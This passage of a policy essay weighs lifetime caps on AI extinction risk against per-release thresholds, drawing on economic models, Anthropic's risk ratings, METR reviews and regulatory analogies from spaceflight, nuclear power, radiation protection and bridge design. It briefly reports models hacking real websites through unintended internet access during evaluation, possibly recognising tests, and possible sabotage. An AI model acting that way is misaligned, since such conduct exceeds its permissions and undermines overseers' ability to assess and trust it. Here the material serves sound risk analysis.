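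Waiting might also make the launch safer. If launching now would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that chance falls by a tenth each year, the basic timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at about eight months. The best wait is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50%, and zero if it is 5% or less. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the first two waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years, but at 5% it is still best to launch at once.

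Under these assumptions, a 5% cap can mean that many people die before launch. With an initial risk of 20%, the developer would have to wait about 13 years for the risk to fall to 5%. At the model's death rate, about 28% of the people alive today would die before then. If the developer launched after eight months instead, most of those people would still be alive at launch, but the launch would have an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

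In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest once developers have the finished system to study. The best pause then often comes just before full deployment and lasts from a few months to a few years. If developers can also test the system, they should launch sooner when it passes and wait longer when it fails. Such tests can also guide decisions under a lifetime budget, since a release with a lower estimated hazard uses less of it. But if waiting becomes more harmful, the budget stays the same unless someone changes the cap.

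Waiting also has practical risks. Bostrom warns that work may move to less careful developers or countries, and that better hardware may lead to a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities when a pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. A lifetime cap increases this last danger, because a developer that has used it up may never again release a model with any hazard.

Repeated postponement is also a form of drift. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. A society could similarly decide every year to launch superintelligence ten years later. Advance commitments could therefore help prevent endless delay as well as the accumulation of too many small risks, while a risk cap guards only against the accumulation.

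The results would change greatly if future generations counted. Bostrom acknowledges that other factors would matter to an overall judgement, and cites one of his earlier papers, in which even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. Olle Häggström is much more critical, and in *Full speed ahead* he considers arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

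People alive today would also disagree about how much risk to accept, so no single cap would suit all of them. Jones finds that poorer people should accept more risk for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young, healthy and comfortable.

Few releases could bring benefits on the scale that Bostrom assumes. A slightly better coding model won't by itself extend human lifespans to 1,400 years, although it may be one of many steps towards a system that does. In that case, the benefit comes from the whole series, and it is unclear how much to credit to each release.

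### Why the benefits don't simply add up

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found a similar problem in choosing which disasters to prevent. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), they show that it can be a mistake for society to carry out every prevention project that is worth more than it costs when the projects are large, or when there are many small ones.

In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at some future date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. While both disasters threaten, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of them, so preventing each one seems worthwhile. But once they have paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs. The best choice is therefore to prevent only one.

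Many small projects together can have the same effect. If preventing each of many small disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them when *γ* is 2 and nine when it is 3. When *γ* is exactly 1, each project in the model can be judged on its own.

Martin and Pindyck model disasters that reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, not AI or extinction. But they extend their model to projects that make good events more likely, and the same reasoning applies to AI releases. Suppose a developer has forty models, each of which has a 0.2% chance of causing extinction and would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 1.5%. With Jones's value of life and *γ* at 2, a gain of about 1.2% is enough to justify a 0.2% risk today. All forty models therefore pass if each is assessed separately against today's economy.

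Yet releasing all forty would be worse than releasing none. As people become richer, they value each further gain less and have more to lose. The best number of releases is thirteen, with a total risk of 2.6%. A 5% cap would prevent the release of all forty but would still allow twenty-five.

An assessor who repeated the calculation after each release, using the new level of consumption, would correctly stop at thirteen. Judging only the next release works here because the models are all alike, but it can fail when the projects differ. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, someone who could prevent only one of three possible disasters should choose the first. But the best plan overall is to prevent only the other two, so someone who starts with the project that looks best on its own misses the best plan.

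### When to change the cap

The argument that survived risk should no longer count is no reason to reject a lifetime cap before the first release, because all the risk is still ahead. It matters later, when the developer has used much of its budget and wants to continue. The cap then depends on a promise that people still have reason to keep.

The benefits of AI and the harm from delay matter more to the size of the cap. A limit of 5% is close to the 4.9% risk that Jones finds acceptable for fast growth without longer lives when *γ* is 2. It is more than twice the acceptable risk when *γ* is 3, and about a sixth of the acceptable risk when *γ* is 2 and AI halves the death rate. Anyone who fixed the cap today would have to guess which case is closest to the truth, so there is good reason to let it change as evidence about the benefits arrives. A run of safe releases may lower the estimated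 hazard of the next model, but it does not justify restoring the part of the budget already used.

Martin and Pindyck's work supports planning a series of releases together, but it does not support any particular cap. Having some budget left also does not make another release worthwhile. In the example with forty models, the developer should stop with almost half of its 5% budget unused.

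## Whether risk estimates are good enough to add up

In the example with forty models, the advice to stop after thirteen depends on knowing that each model carries a 0.2% risk of extinction. No developer can measure a model's risk that precisely, so both rules must use estimates. To apply a per-release threshold, a developer needs to estimate only whether a model is above or below the limit, and a rough estimate is enough if the model is far below it. A budget adds the estimates together, so the size of each one matters even when no model is near the threshold.

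The estimates must also be comparable. A 0.1% risk from a 2026 model and a 0.1% risk from a 2029 model can be added only if both figures refer to the same catastrophe, use the same baseline and cover each model's whole time in service.

### Why developers test abilities instead

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are a better guide in theory, but capability thresholds are easier to use in practice. A risk threshold refers directly to the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about. It also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then persuade itself that the risk is acceptable, and it avoids committing the company too early to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

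However, they consider AI risks extremely hard to estimate, and they warn that a risk threshold may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A budget would strengthen this temptation, because a low estimate for one model leaves more of the budget for the next.

They therefore recommend using a tolerable level of risk to help set the capability thresholds. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. They use it to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have a 2% chance of leading to one without safeguards. Safeguards that prevented 95% of those catastrophes would reduce the risk to 0.1%. The company then only has to test for the ability and, if a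 model has it, require those safeguards.

With this method, analysts use the probability only to set the capability threshold. Testers then report whether a model has the ability, so a model just short of the threshold passes in the same way as one far below it. That is enough to decide on one release, but it doesn't produce a risk estimate for each release that could be added up in a budget.

Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. When they wrote, they found no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Sixteen companies had just promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. Since then, Anthropic has begun publishing risk ratings, and OpenAI has reported that it estimates probabilities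 for several kinds of catastrophe.

Capability tests have also become less decisive. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* mentions a need for new ways to assess research ability as models reach the top scores on existing tests. The gap in difficulty between capability thresholds and risk thresholds has probably narrowed, partly because capability thresholds have become harder to apply.

Combining risks is still an unsolved problem. Ziosi and colleagues include measuring risk across developers among their open problems, and they report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A total can include only the dangers somebody has identified, so every estimate based on an incomplete list is too low.

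Their review follows the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies and estimates the risks. A budget would fit that order, since someone has to choose the cap first. The EU's AI Act contains a partial precedent for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, a separate category from general-purpose models. Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. This requirement covers the combined risk from one system, but it sets no numerical limit and does not cover the total risk across systems.

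### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk

Anthropic has published ratings of the risk from misaligned models since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use that summer. Later ratings appear in the Risk Report for February, the *Risk Report* for August (Anthropic, 2026) and documents about single models, such as the *System Cards* for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic first called the threat sabotage and later called it misalignment in high-stakes settings.

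| Date | Source | What it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Risk Report | All models | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, risk update | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
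| June 2026 | Anthropic, system card | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low, corrected from "low" in the summary |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, system card | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, system card | Claude Opus 5 | No new concerns compared with Fable 5, itself rated very low |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, Risk Report | Models up to 15 July, including internal ones | Low |
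| September 2026 | Anthropic, system card | Claude Fable 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

All the ratings are verbal. Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk threshold can also be verbal, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is low, but they found that regulators very rarely use such thresholds.

Ratings of "very low" cannot be added up because they rank risks without giving their size. If "very low" meant anything up to 0.1%, forty independent releases with that rating could carry a total risk of up to 3.9%. If it meant anything up to 0.5%, the total could reach 18.2%. A developer could solve this part of the problem by publishing the range of probabilities each rating stands for and the period it covers. The summary of Anthropic's February report includes neither the ranges nor the periods.

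The scale is also too coarse to show gradual change. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its earlier models, and Sonnet 5 riskier than earlier Sonnets, yet both times the rating stayed at "very low". A running total of risk would have grown faster with each of these models.

A small wording error in a risk rating could cause a large error in a risk budget. On 25 June, Anthropic changed the rating in its summary for Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. If "low" meant a probability ten times higher than "very low", the original summary would have counted ten times too much risk against the budget.

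### What the ratings measure

Assigning a number to each rating, such as "very low", would not settle what the number refers to. The summary of Anthropic's February report rates the risks from three of its four threats as very low: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and known chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risks from the fourth, new chemical and biological weapons, as low, with substantial uncertainty.

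Simply adding the four would be a mistake, because the sabotage rating concerns a different sort of event. Anthropic is mainly worried about sabotage that greatly increases the likelihood of some other catastrophe, for instance by half. If the other catastrophes have a 4% chance, and there is a 1% chance of sabotage that would raise this to 6%, the sabotage adds 1% of 2 percentage points, or 0.02 points, so adding the full 1% would overstate its contribution by a factor of fifty.

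The baselines don't suit a budget either. For each threat, the February report considers marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers, and absolute risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Absolute risk is useful for judging whether Anthropic's practices would be safe for everyone to adopt. But a company budget has to count the risk from that company's own models, and an industry budget has to include the risk from the models other developers actually have, which may be less well protected.

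The August report comes closer to a calculation. According to Mowshowitz, it divides the risk from misalignment into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

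If the three parts were expressed as numbers instead of words, multiplying them would give a figure that a budget could use, as long as the severity of the harm were also fixed. The figure might still be very uncertain. If each part could be three times too high or too low, the figure could be 27 times too high or too low.

This argument's claims supported a rating of "very low", according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic chose "low" because the incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Raising the rating was prudent, and Mowshowitz agreed with it. However, a reader can't tell how much of the "low" rating reflects Anthropic's best estimate and how much is an allowance for doubt. Anyone adding up risks for a budget would need to know this to avoid counting the same allowance again for every model.

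### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the danger from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. This criticism of the argument does not by itself imply that the risk was higher.

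The two sides were closer in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR endorsed the risk rating more readily than the verdict on capabilities, although capabilities are supposed to be easier to assess. The two sides may agree less about the risk than it seems, since two assessors could both call a risk low even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of ten.

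Some reviews depend heavily on the developer's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can find weak arguments but may not notice if the facts they were given are wrong or incomplete.

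METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a more promising model for comparable estimates. In this pilot, METR assessed misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Having one assessor for all four companies removes some of the differences in method that make companies' own ratings hard to compare. A lifetime budget would need the same consistency over many years, while the models and tests kept changing.

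### When every estimate is wrong in the same direction

Suppose a developer estimates the hazard of each of forty independent releases at 0.1%. Its method has a flaw that could make every estimate ten times too high or ten times too low.

| True hazard of each release | Total risk of forty releases | Within a 5% cap? | Within a 1% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | Yes | No |
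| 1% | 33.1% | No | No |

The estimated total risk is below the 5% cap but above the 1% cap. If the estimates are ten times too high, the 1% cap would stop a series of releases whose real total is 0.4%. If they are ten times too low, the real total would be more than six times the 5% cap, even though the developer's recorded total was below it.

Errors that differ from model to model are much less of a problem. Suppose the true hazard behind each 0.1% estimate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the forty hazards will usually add up to between 3.4% and 4.6%, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 5%. If all forty estimates share the same error, the sum is either 2% or 6%, so the chance of exceeding 5% is one half. Adding more models doesn't make the errors cancel in this case, because each new estimate is off in the same direction.

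There are good reasons to expect the estimates to share errors. Anthropic's February report examines eight ways Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and for each it cites the model's apparent lack of harmful goals as a moderate or strong reason to think the risk is low. If the tests of its goals were misleading, all eight assessments would be too optimistic. The August report also relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so a mistake about those models could carry over to later ones. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

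Faulty safeguards can have the same effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on those platforms during that time. The February report had listed these filters among the main protections for Anthropic's more capable models. If Anthropic had been keeping a risk budget, it would have had to recheck every estimate that relied on them.

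Uncertainty about a shared error also raises the expected total. If the three hazards in the table are equally likely, the average total is 12.5%, more than three times the 3.9% that follows from the middle estimate, because the high case adds far more risk than the low case removes. A developer should therefore count against the budget the average hazard over all the cases it considers possible, which may be much higher than its single most plausible estimate. Anthropic's decision to raise its August rating because of greater uncertainty is consistent with this.

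### What testing can and cannot measure

Developers could correct such errors only very slowly from experience. If the three hazards in the table start out equally likely, forty releases without a catastrophe lower the probability that the highest is the true one only from 33% to 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.1% per release, a developer would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. At twelve releases a year, that would take 250 years, and the later models would hardly be comparable with the first.

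A yearly limit on extinction risk would be even further beyond direct measurement. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk that it happens. UK nuclear regulators regard a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and applying that level to extinction would give a limit of one in a million per year. Confirming from experience alone that the risk was within this limit would take about three million years without an extinction.

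Less serious events are common enough to count. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is a rate of about one in 47,000. Anthropic noticed this only during a later review, so counts of such events can be incomplete for some time.

To get from this rate to a probability of catastrophe, analysts would have to estimate how often similar incidents would happen in normal use, how many would go undetected, and how many of those would lead to irreversible harm. They could measure some of these steps but would have to guess at others. The guesses about later steps are the least certain, and analysts might use the same ones for every model.

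### Keeping a budget with poor estimates

One reply is to count each release against the budget at the highest hazard that the evidence reasonably allows. If a developer's best estimate is 0.1% but the hazard could be 1%, it would count 1%. This protects the cap as long as the upper bounds are right, but a 5% budget would then allow only five releases, compared with 51 at 0.1% each. One of the main attractions of this approach is that the developer would have a strong incentive to pay for research that narrowed the range.

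Another option is a safety margin on the total. Someone willing to accept a 5% risk could set the cap at 0.5%, which leaves room for estimates that are ten times too low. If all the estimates share the same error, this has almost the same effect as multiplying each one by ten. If the errors are independent, a margin on the total can be much smaller than the sum of separate margins on each estimate. In the example where each hazard was either 0.05% or 0.15%, the developer could add 1 percentage point to its 4% estimate to allow for error, while counting every release at 0.15% would add 2.

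Regulators could also require companies to estimate the risk of each release, even while the estimates are poor. Two teams could separately estimate the probability of the same defined catastrophe before launch and publish both figures. They could also forecast events that happen often enough to check within months, such as successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Bad forecasts of those events would be a reason for larger margins, though good ones would not prove that the estimates of catastrophe were right. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues similarly encouraged companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds.

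Poor estimates undermine per-release thresholds too. If a developer estimates every hazard at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, each model passes a 0.5% threshold that it should fail, and the developer can go on releasing such models indefinitely. Under a 5% lifetime budget, the developer would have to stop after 51 releases, but the real cumulative risk would already be 40%. If the true hazard were instead 0.01%, the developer would have to stop at the same point, with a real cumulative risk of only 0.5%, and people would lose the benefits of further models for very little gain in safety.

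Switching to capability thresholds doesn't remove the problem, because allowing models below a certain level of ability means accepting some probability of catastrophe, even if no one has written it down. But these thresholds, like the rule that a new model must be no riskier than the last, require only a rough ordering of models by risk. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" may be good enough for that. A budget needs probabilities, and the developer should not be the only one estimating them, because it could release more models within its budget by underestimating the risk.

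## Limits on total risk in spaceflight, nuclear power and radiation protection

Long before AI developers, regulators in other fields had to choose between limiting the risk from each activity and limiting total risk. US space regulators limit the risk to the public from each launch, regardless of the number of launches. Nuclear regulators check both the risk that a change adds to a power plant and the plant's total risk. NASA limits each astronaut's radiation exposure over a whole career, and bridge engineers aim for a low chance of failure over 75 years. The nuclear rule comes closest to combining a per-release threshold with a budget, but it limits risk per year, so it would not cap lifetime risk.

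### One launch at a time

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. Its main limit is on expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if it were repeated many times. *Safety criteria*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the limit at 0.0001 casualties among the general public per launch. No individual member of the public may face a risk above 1 in a million. Each re-entry has a separate allowance of the same size.

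A company can hold one licence for many launches. Each launch must then meet the same safety criteria, regardless of how many there are, according to the FAA's report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). A hundred launches at the limit would cause 0.01 casualties on average, and ten thousand would cause one. The FAA reviews the cumulative environmental effects of launches under one licence, but not the cumulative danger to people.

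Military test ranges have more discretion. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) are advisory, and each range commander sets the limits for missions flown there. A commander can accept a risk above those limits when a mission's needs or the national interest justify it, but must weigh the extra risk against the benefits and record the decision, preferably before the mission. A reviewer could use these records to see how often commanders had accepted risks above the limits.

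### Ten thousand satellites a year

Operators usually dispose of satellites in low orbits by letting them fall into the atmosphere, where they burn up mostly or entirely. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US commercial satellites, requires each one's risk of causing a casualty to be below 1 in 10,000. The US government adopted that figure as a guideline in 2001, long before companies planned constellations of thousands of satellites.

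For its report to Congress, the FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, to estimate the total risk. The forecast assumed that twelve large constellations proposed by March 2021 would be fully operating in 2035. Most of the risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. If pieces of Starlink satellites survived re-entry, about 28,000 hazardous fragments would fall each year. They would cause about 0.6 casualties a year, or one every 20 months, compared with 0.07 from all falling space debris in 2021.

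The FAA expected roughly 10,000 satellites to re-enter each year. Dividing the 0.6 expected casualties per year among them gives 0.00006 per satellite, below the limit of 0.0001. The average satellite would therefore pass, although together they would probably kill or injure several people per decade. If every satellite were exactly at the limit, the expected total would be one casualty per year.

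The FAA's more precise figure for 2035 is 0.61 expected casualties. Its report at one point describes this as a 61% chance that debris will kill someone that year, which treats the sum of many small risks as a probability. If the casualties are independent, the chance of at least one is about 46%.

Expected casualties also don't show how the harm is distributed. The report puts the chance of debris bringing down an aircraft in 2035 at 0.07% and assumes 120 people on board, so the expected number of casualties is 0.084. A rule based on expected casualties treats one crash that kills 120 people the same as 120 accidents that each kill one person.

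No one was responsible for keeping the satellites' total casualty risk within a limit. Under US government guidance from 2019, programmes with large constellations should limit their cumulative casualty risk, but the guidance sets no maximum. The FCC asked for comments on regulating cumulative risk. Companies that operated or might operate large constellations preferred to assess each satellite separately, while other commenters preferred to assess the cumulative risk. When the FAA reported to Congress, the FCC still had no limit on cumulative risk.

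The FAA considered a yearly risk budget and found several practical difficulties. If the first applicants could use as much of the budget as they needed, there might be none left for later ones. If all the year's applicants shared it equally, they would have to apply at the start of the year. A regulator could also use a rolling average, but it would still have to choose whether to count a satellite's risk in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which is hard to predict. An AI regulator with a yearly limit would face a similar choice, since a model can cause harm long after its release.

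The FAA's limited authority is another obstacle. If a company launched 50 satellites on FAA-licensed rockets and 50 on foreign ones, the agency could not assess all 100. It would also need to complete a formal rulemaking process before regulating the cumulative risk, and it would not do so if the FCC acted first.

A per-satellite limit is easier to defend when the risk to each person is tiny. If 0.6 casualties a year are spread across eight billion people, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 13 billion. The FAA considers individual risk a better measure than collective risk for such rare harms. For human extinction, the two measures are equivalent because everyone would die.

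### SpaceX's objection

SpaceX demanded that the FAA retract the report. One of its principal engineers called the analysis "deeply flawed" in a letter described in AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*. SpaceX argued that the estimate relied on 23-year-old data about Iridium satellites, which did not burn up completely, whereas Starlink satellites do. It added that nobody had reported debris from the 358 Starlink satellites it had scrapped. According to ABC17 News, the Aerospace Corporation responded that it was in contact with SpaceX and others to review and update the data.

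The FAA had already accepted that the risk would hardly rise if SpaceX was right, because Starlink accounted for more than 85% of the predicted risk in 2035. But the Aerospace Corporation had estimated that each satellite could leave three pieces weighing 300 grams, and the FAA chose the more cautious assumption.

In August 2024, someone found a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. According to Starlink, software from NASA and the European Space Agency had predicted that this part would burn up. A rocket failure had left the satellite in a very low orbit, and it probably did not tumble as Starlink satellites normally do before re-entry, so it broke up at a lower altitude than predicted. The investigation also found that the software incorrectly modeled how small parts heat up while still attached to a larger structure.

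Starlink corrected the heating rates in its analyses of all current and future satellites. It describes the piece as the only Starlink fragment known to have survived when the software predicted it would not. It now puts the casualty risk from each of its latest satellites at less than 1 in 100 million, partly because it steers them towards the open ocean. In a later report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) claimed that its satellites pose "no calculable risk to life on the ground".

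If each re-entry had a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a casualty, 10,000 re-entries a year would cause an expected 0.0001 casualties, about 6,000 times fewer than the FAA's estimate. Each satellite meets the FCC's limit on either estimate, so the FCC can approve the satellites without deciding which estimate is right. If the FCC capped the total at 0.01 casualties a year, it would have to decide, because the constellations would far exceed the cap on the FAA's estimate but use only 1% of it on the lower one.

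The disagreement is mostly about how much of a Starlink satellite survives re-entry. A mistake about this would shift thousands of estimates in the same direction, as a shared error would in AI risk estimates.

### A nuclear plant's total

Nuclear regulators often state limits per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the US limit for serious damage to a reactor's core as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit as 1 in 100,000. Core damage is not necessarily a catastrophe for the public, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material. At the US limit, a fleet of 100 reactors operating for 40 years would have about a 33% chance of at least one accident with serious core damage.

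When a plant's owner wants to change its design or operation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also consider how much risk the change would add. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, compares the increase in core-damage frequency with the plant's total. Owners estimate both with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways an accident could happen and how often each might occur.

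| Effect on core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Decrease | The change satisfies the guideline for core damage |
| Increase of less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| Increase of 1 to 10 in a million | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| Increase of more than 10 in a million | Does not normally consider the change |

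The guide has a parallel set of limits for large, early releases of radioactive material, each ten times lower. A change has to satisfy both sets. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and examines proposals more closely the nearer they are to one.

Suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 40 in a million per year, and its owner wants to test some emergency pumps less often. The change would add 3 in a million, for a total of 43 in a million. Because that is well below 100 in a million, the NRC would consider the change. The owner would still have to show that the plant kept enough layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and would have to monitor the pumps afterwards.

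If the plant's total were already 200 in a million, the same change would fail. Even a change that added only 0.5 in a million could lead the NRC to ask why the owner wasn't reducing the plant's risk instead. Two plants can therefore get different answers about identical changes, like the established developer and the newcomer with identical AI models. But the nuclear rule counts only a plant's yearly risk from now on, so thirty years of safe operation don't use up or restore any allowance.

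An owner could still try to split a large change into small ones. An increase of 12 in a million would normally be too large, but fifteen changes that each added 0.8 in a million would all fall in the lowest band. The guide addresses this by requiring a record of earlier changes. Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes their effects. If some are missing, the owner must list them with their calculated risks. If a proposal comes close to a limit, the owner must also describe the cumulative effect of previous changes and the trend in the plant's risk.

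These records would show the fifteen changes but not automatically stop them. The plant's total would rise only from 40 to 52 in a million, still below the guideline. NRC (1997) quotes a draft of the guide that included, as a main principle, that risk increases "and their cumulative effect" should be small. In the 2018 version, that principle mentions only the increases, and the cumulative effect appears in the more detailed guidance.

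Owners can also propose a package of related changes that offsets new risks by reducing old ones. But the NRC does not let them offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, by reducing the risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. An AI budget that gave developers credit for risks their models reduced could include a similar restriction.

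The nuclear limits could be scaled up for a 5% cap on AI risk. A release with a hazard below 0.05% would need only a basic assessment and an entry in the running total. A hazard between 0.05% and 0.5% would be acceptable only if the developer could show that the total was still below 5%, and a higher hazard would normally rule out the release. Even the smallest hazards would have to count towards the total, because a hundred releases at 0.05% would use nearly the whole 5%. The lifetime total could never fall, whereas a plant's owner can reduce its yearly risk by installing better equipment.

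The guide is voluntary, and its numbers are only one part of the NRC's decision. The NRC could have allowed larger increases in risk, but chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety issues were still emerging in a mature industry. The NRC also asks owners to compare the average of the possible risk values with the limits, and an AI risk budget should use the average too.

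### An astronaut's career

NASA's radiation limit is a lifetime budget. Its health standard limits every astronaut to the same total dose from spaceflight over a career, 600 millisieverts. Millisieverts measure the amount of radiation, adjusted for the biological harm it can do. Each mission uses part of the allowance, and time on the ground doesn't restore it. NASA derived the limit from an average estimated risk of 3% that the radiation would eventually cause a fatal cancer in a 35-year-old woman, whom its model treated as especially vulnerable.

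Radiation protection adds up doses because it generally assumes that the risk of cancer rises with the total dose. A cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it, so an astronaut who returns safely has not yet survived the radiation risk of the mission. By contrast, most of the risk from an AI release may be over once the model has left service without causing a catastrophe. The argument against counting survived risks is therefore much weaker for radiation than for AI.

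The main complaint is that the limit can end careers. Suppose a long stay on a space station gives an astronaut 80 millisieverts. Someone who has already received 550 can't go but a newcomer can, even though the newcomer may be less skilled and the mission would add about the same risk for either of them. NASA's earlier rule limited each astronaut's estimated cancer risk instead of the dose, so women and younger astronauts reached the limit after less time in space, a difference that the uniform limit removed.

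A mission to Mars could expose an astronaut to more radiation than the budget allows. Scientists used measurements that NASA's Curiosity rover took on the way to Mars and on its surface to estimate a dose of about 1,000 millisieverts for a round trip. NASA would have to improve the shielding, shorten the journey or make an exception to its limit. It could still measure the dose each astronaut received, but no AI developer can measure the hazard of a model.

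### A bridge's 75 years

The US design code for highway bridges aims for a reliability index of 3.5 over 75 years. The index measures the gap between a component's average safety margin and failure, in standard deviations of that margin. If the margin follows a normal distribution, an index of 3.5 means a failure probability of about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300. With *p* as the risk over 75 years, the equivalent constant yearly risk is

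$$1-(1-p)^{1/75} \approx 0.00031\%$$

This is about 1 in 320,000 per year. Failure here means that the load on a component exceeds its strength. The bridge may not collapse, because other parts can sometimes carry the load.

The safety factors in the code already reflect this calculation, and nobody deducts each year's risk from an allowance for the bridge. If traffic becomes heavier or steel corrodes, engineers can reassess the bridge, strengthen it or restrict the weight of vehicles. If the bridge stays in service for another 75 years at the same yearly risk, the total risk roughly doubles to 1 in 2,150.

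The target applies to a single component over its lifetime and doesn't cap the total risk across a country's road network. If 100,000 bridges each had one critical component that just met the target, about 23 of those components would fail within 75 years. A per-release threshold for AI likewise doesn't cap the total risk from all releases.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

At the AI Action Summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies and researchers together with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's article about the discussion reports doubts that AI developers could set the precise probability limits common in those industries. Frontier models are new and keep changing, and there is little data on past incidents. The models also have many uses, which makes it harder to foresee all the ways they could cause harm.

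Some participants disagreed because nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss risk thresholds for it. Novelty alone is therefore a weak reason not to try setting them for AI. But nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a rare accident partly from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers have no comparable list of components whose separate failure rates would explain most of the danger. Even for nuclear plants, risk models cannot directly account for some influences, such as how well an organisation works, according to the NRC's guide.

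The established methods also suit designs that stay largely the same. A plant owner usually modifies a reactor that engineers have already studied, and a bridge may stand for decades with few changes, but a new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had. The Starlink fragment is a warning because the standard software failed in unusual conditions, even though the physics of heat and falling objects is far better understood than the behaviour of AI models.

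The possible harm also differs from that of AI. Falling debris might kill one person, or everyone on an aircraft, and a bridge failure might kill dozens. Survivors can investigate such an accident and change the rules. Behrens and Özcan observe that high-risk industries often adopted formal risk limits only after a prominent accident. For instance, the United States passed a dam safety law in 1978 after several major dam failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from what happened. The lack of a total cap on risk in spaceflight or bridge design is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't need one.

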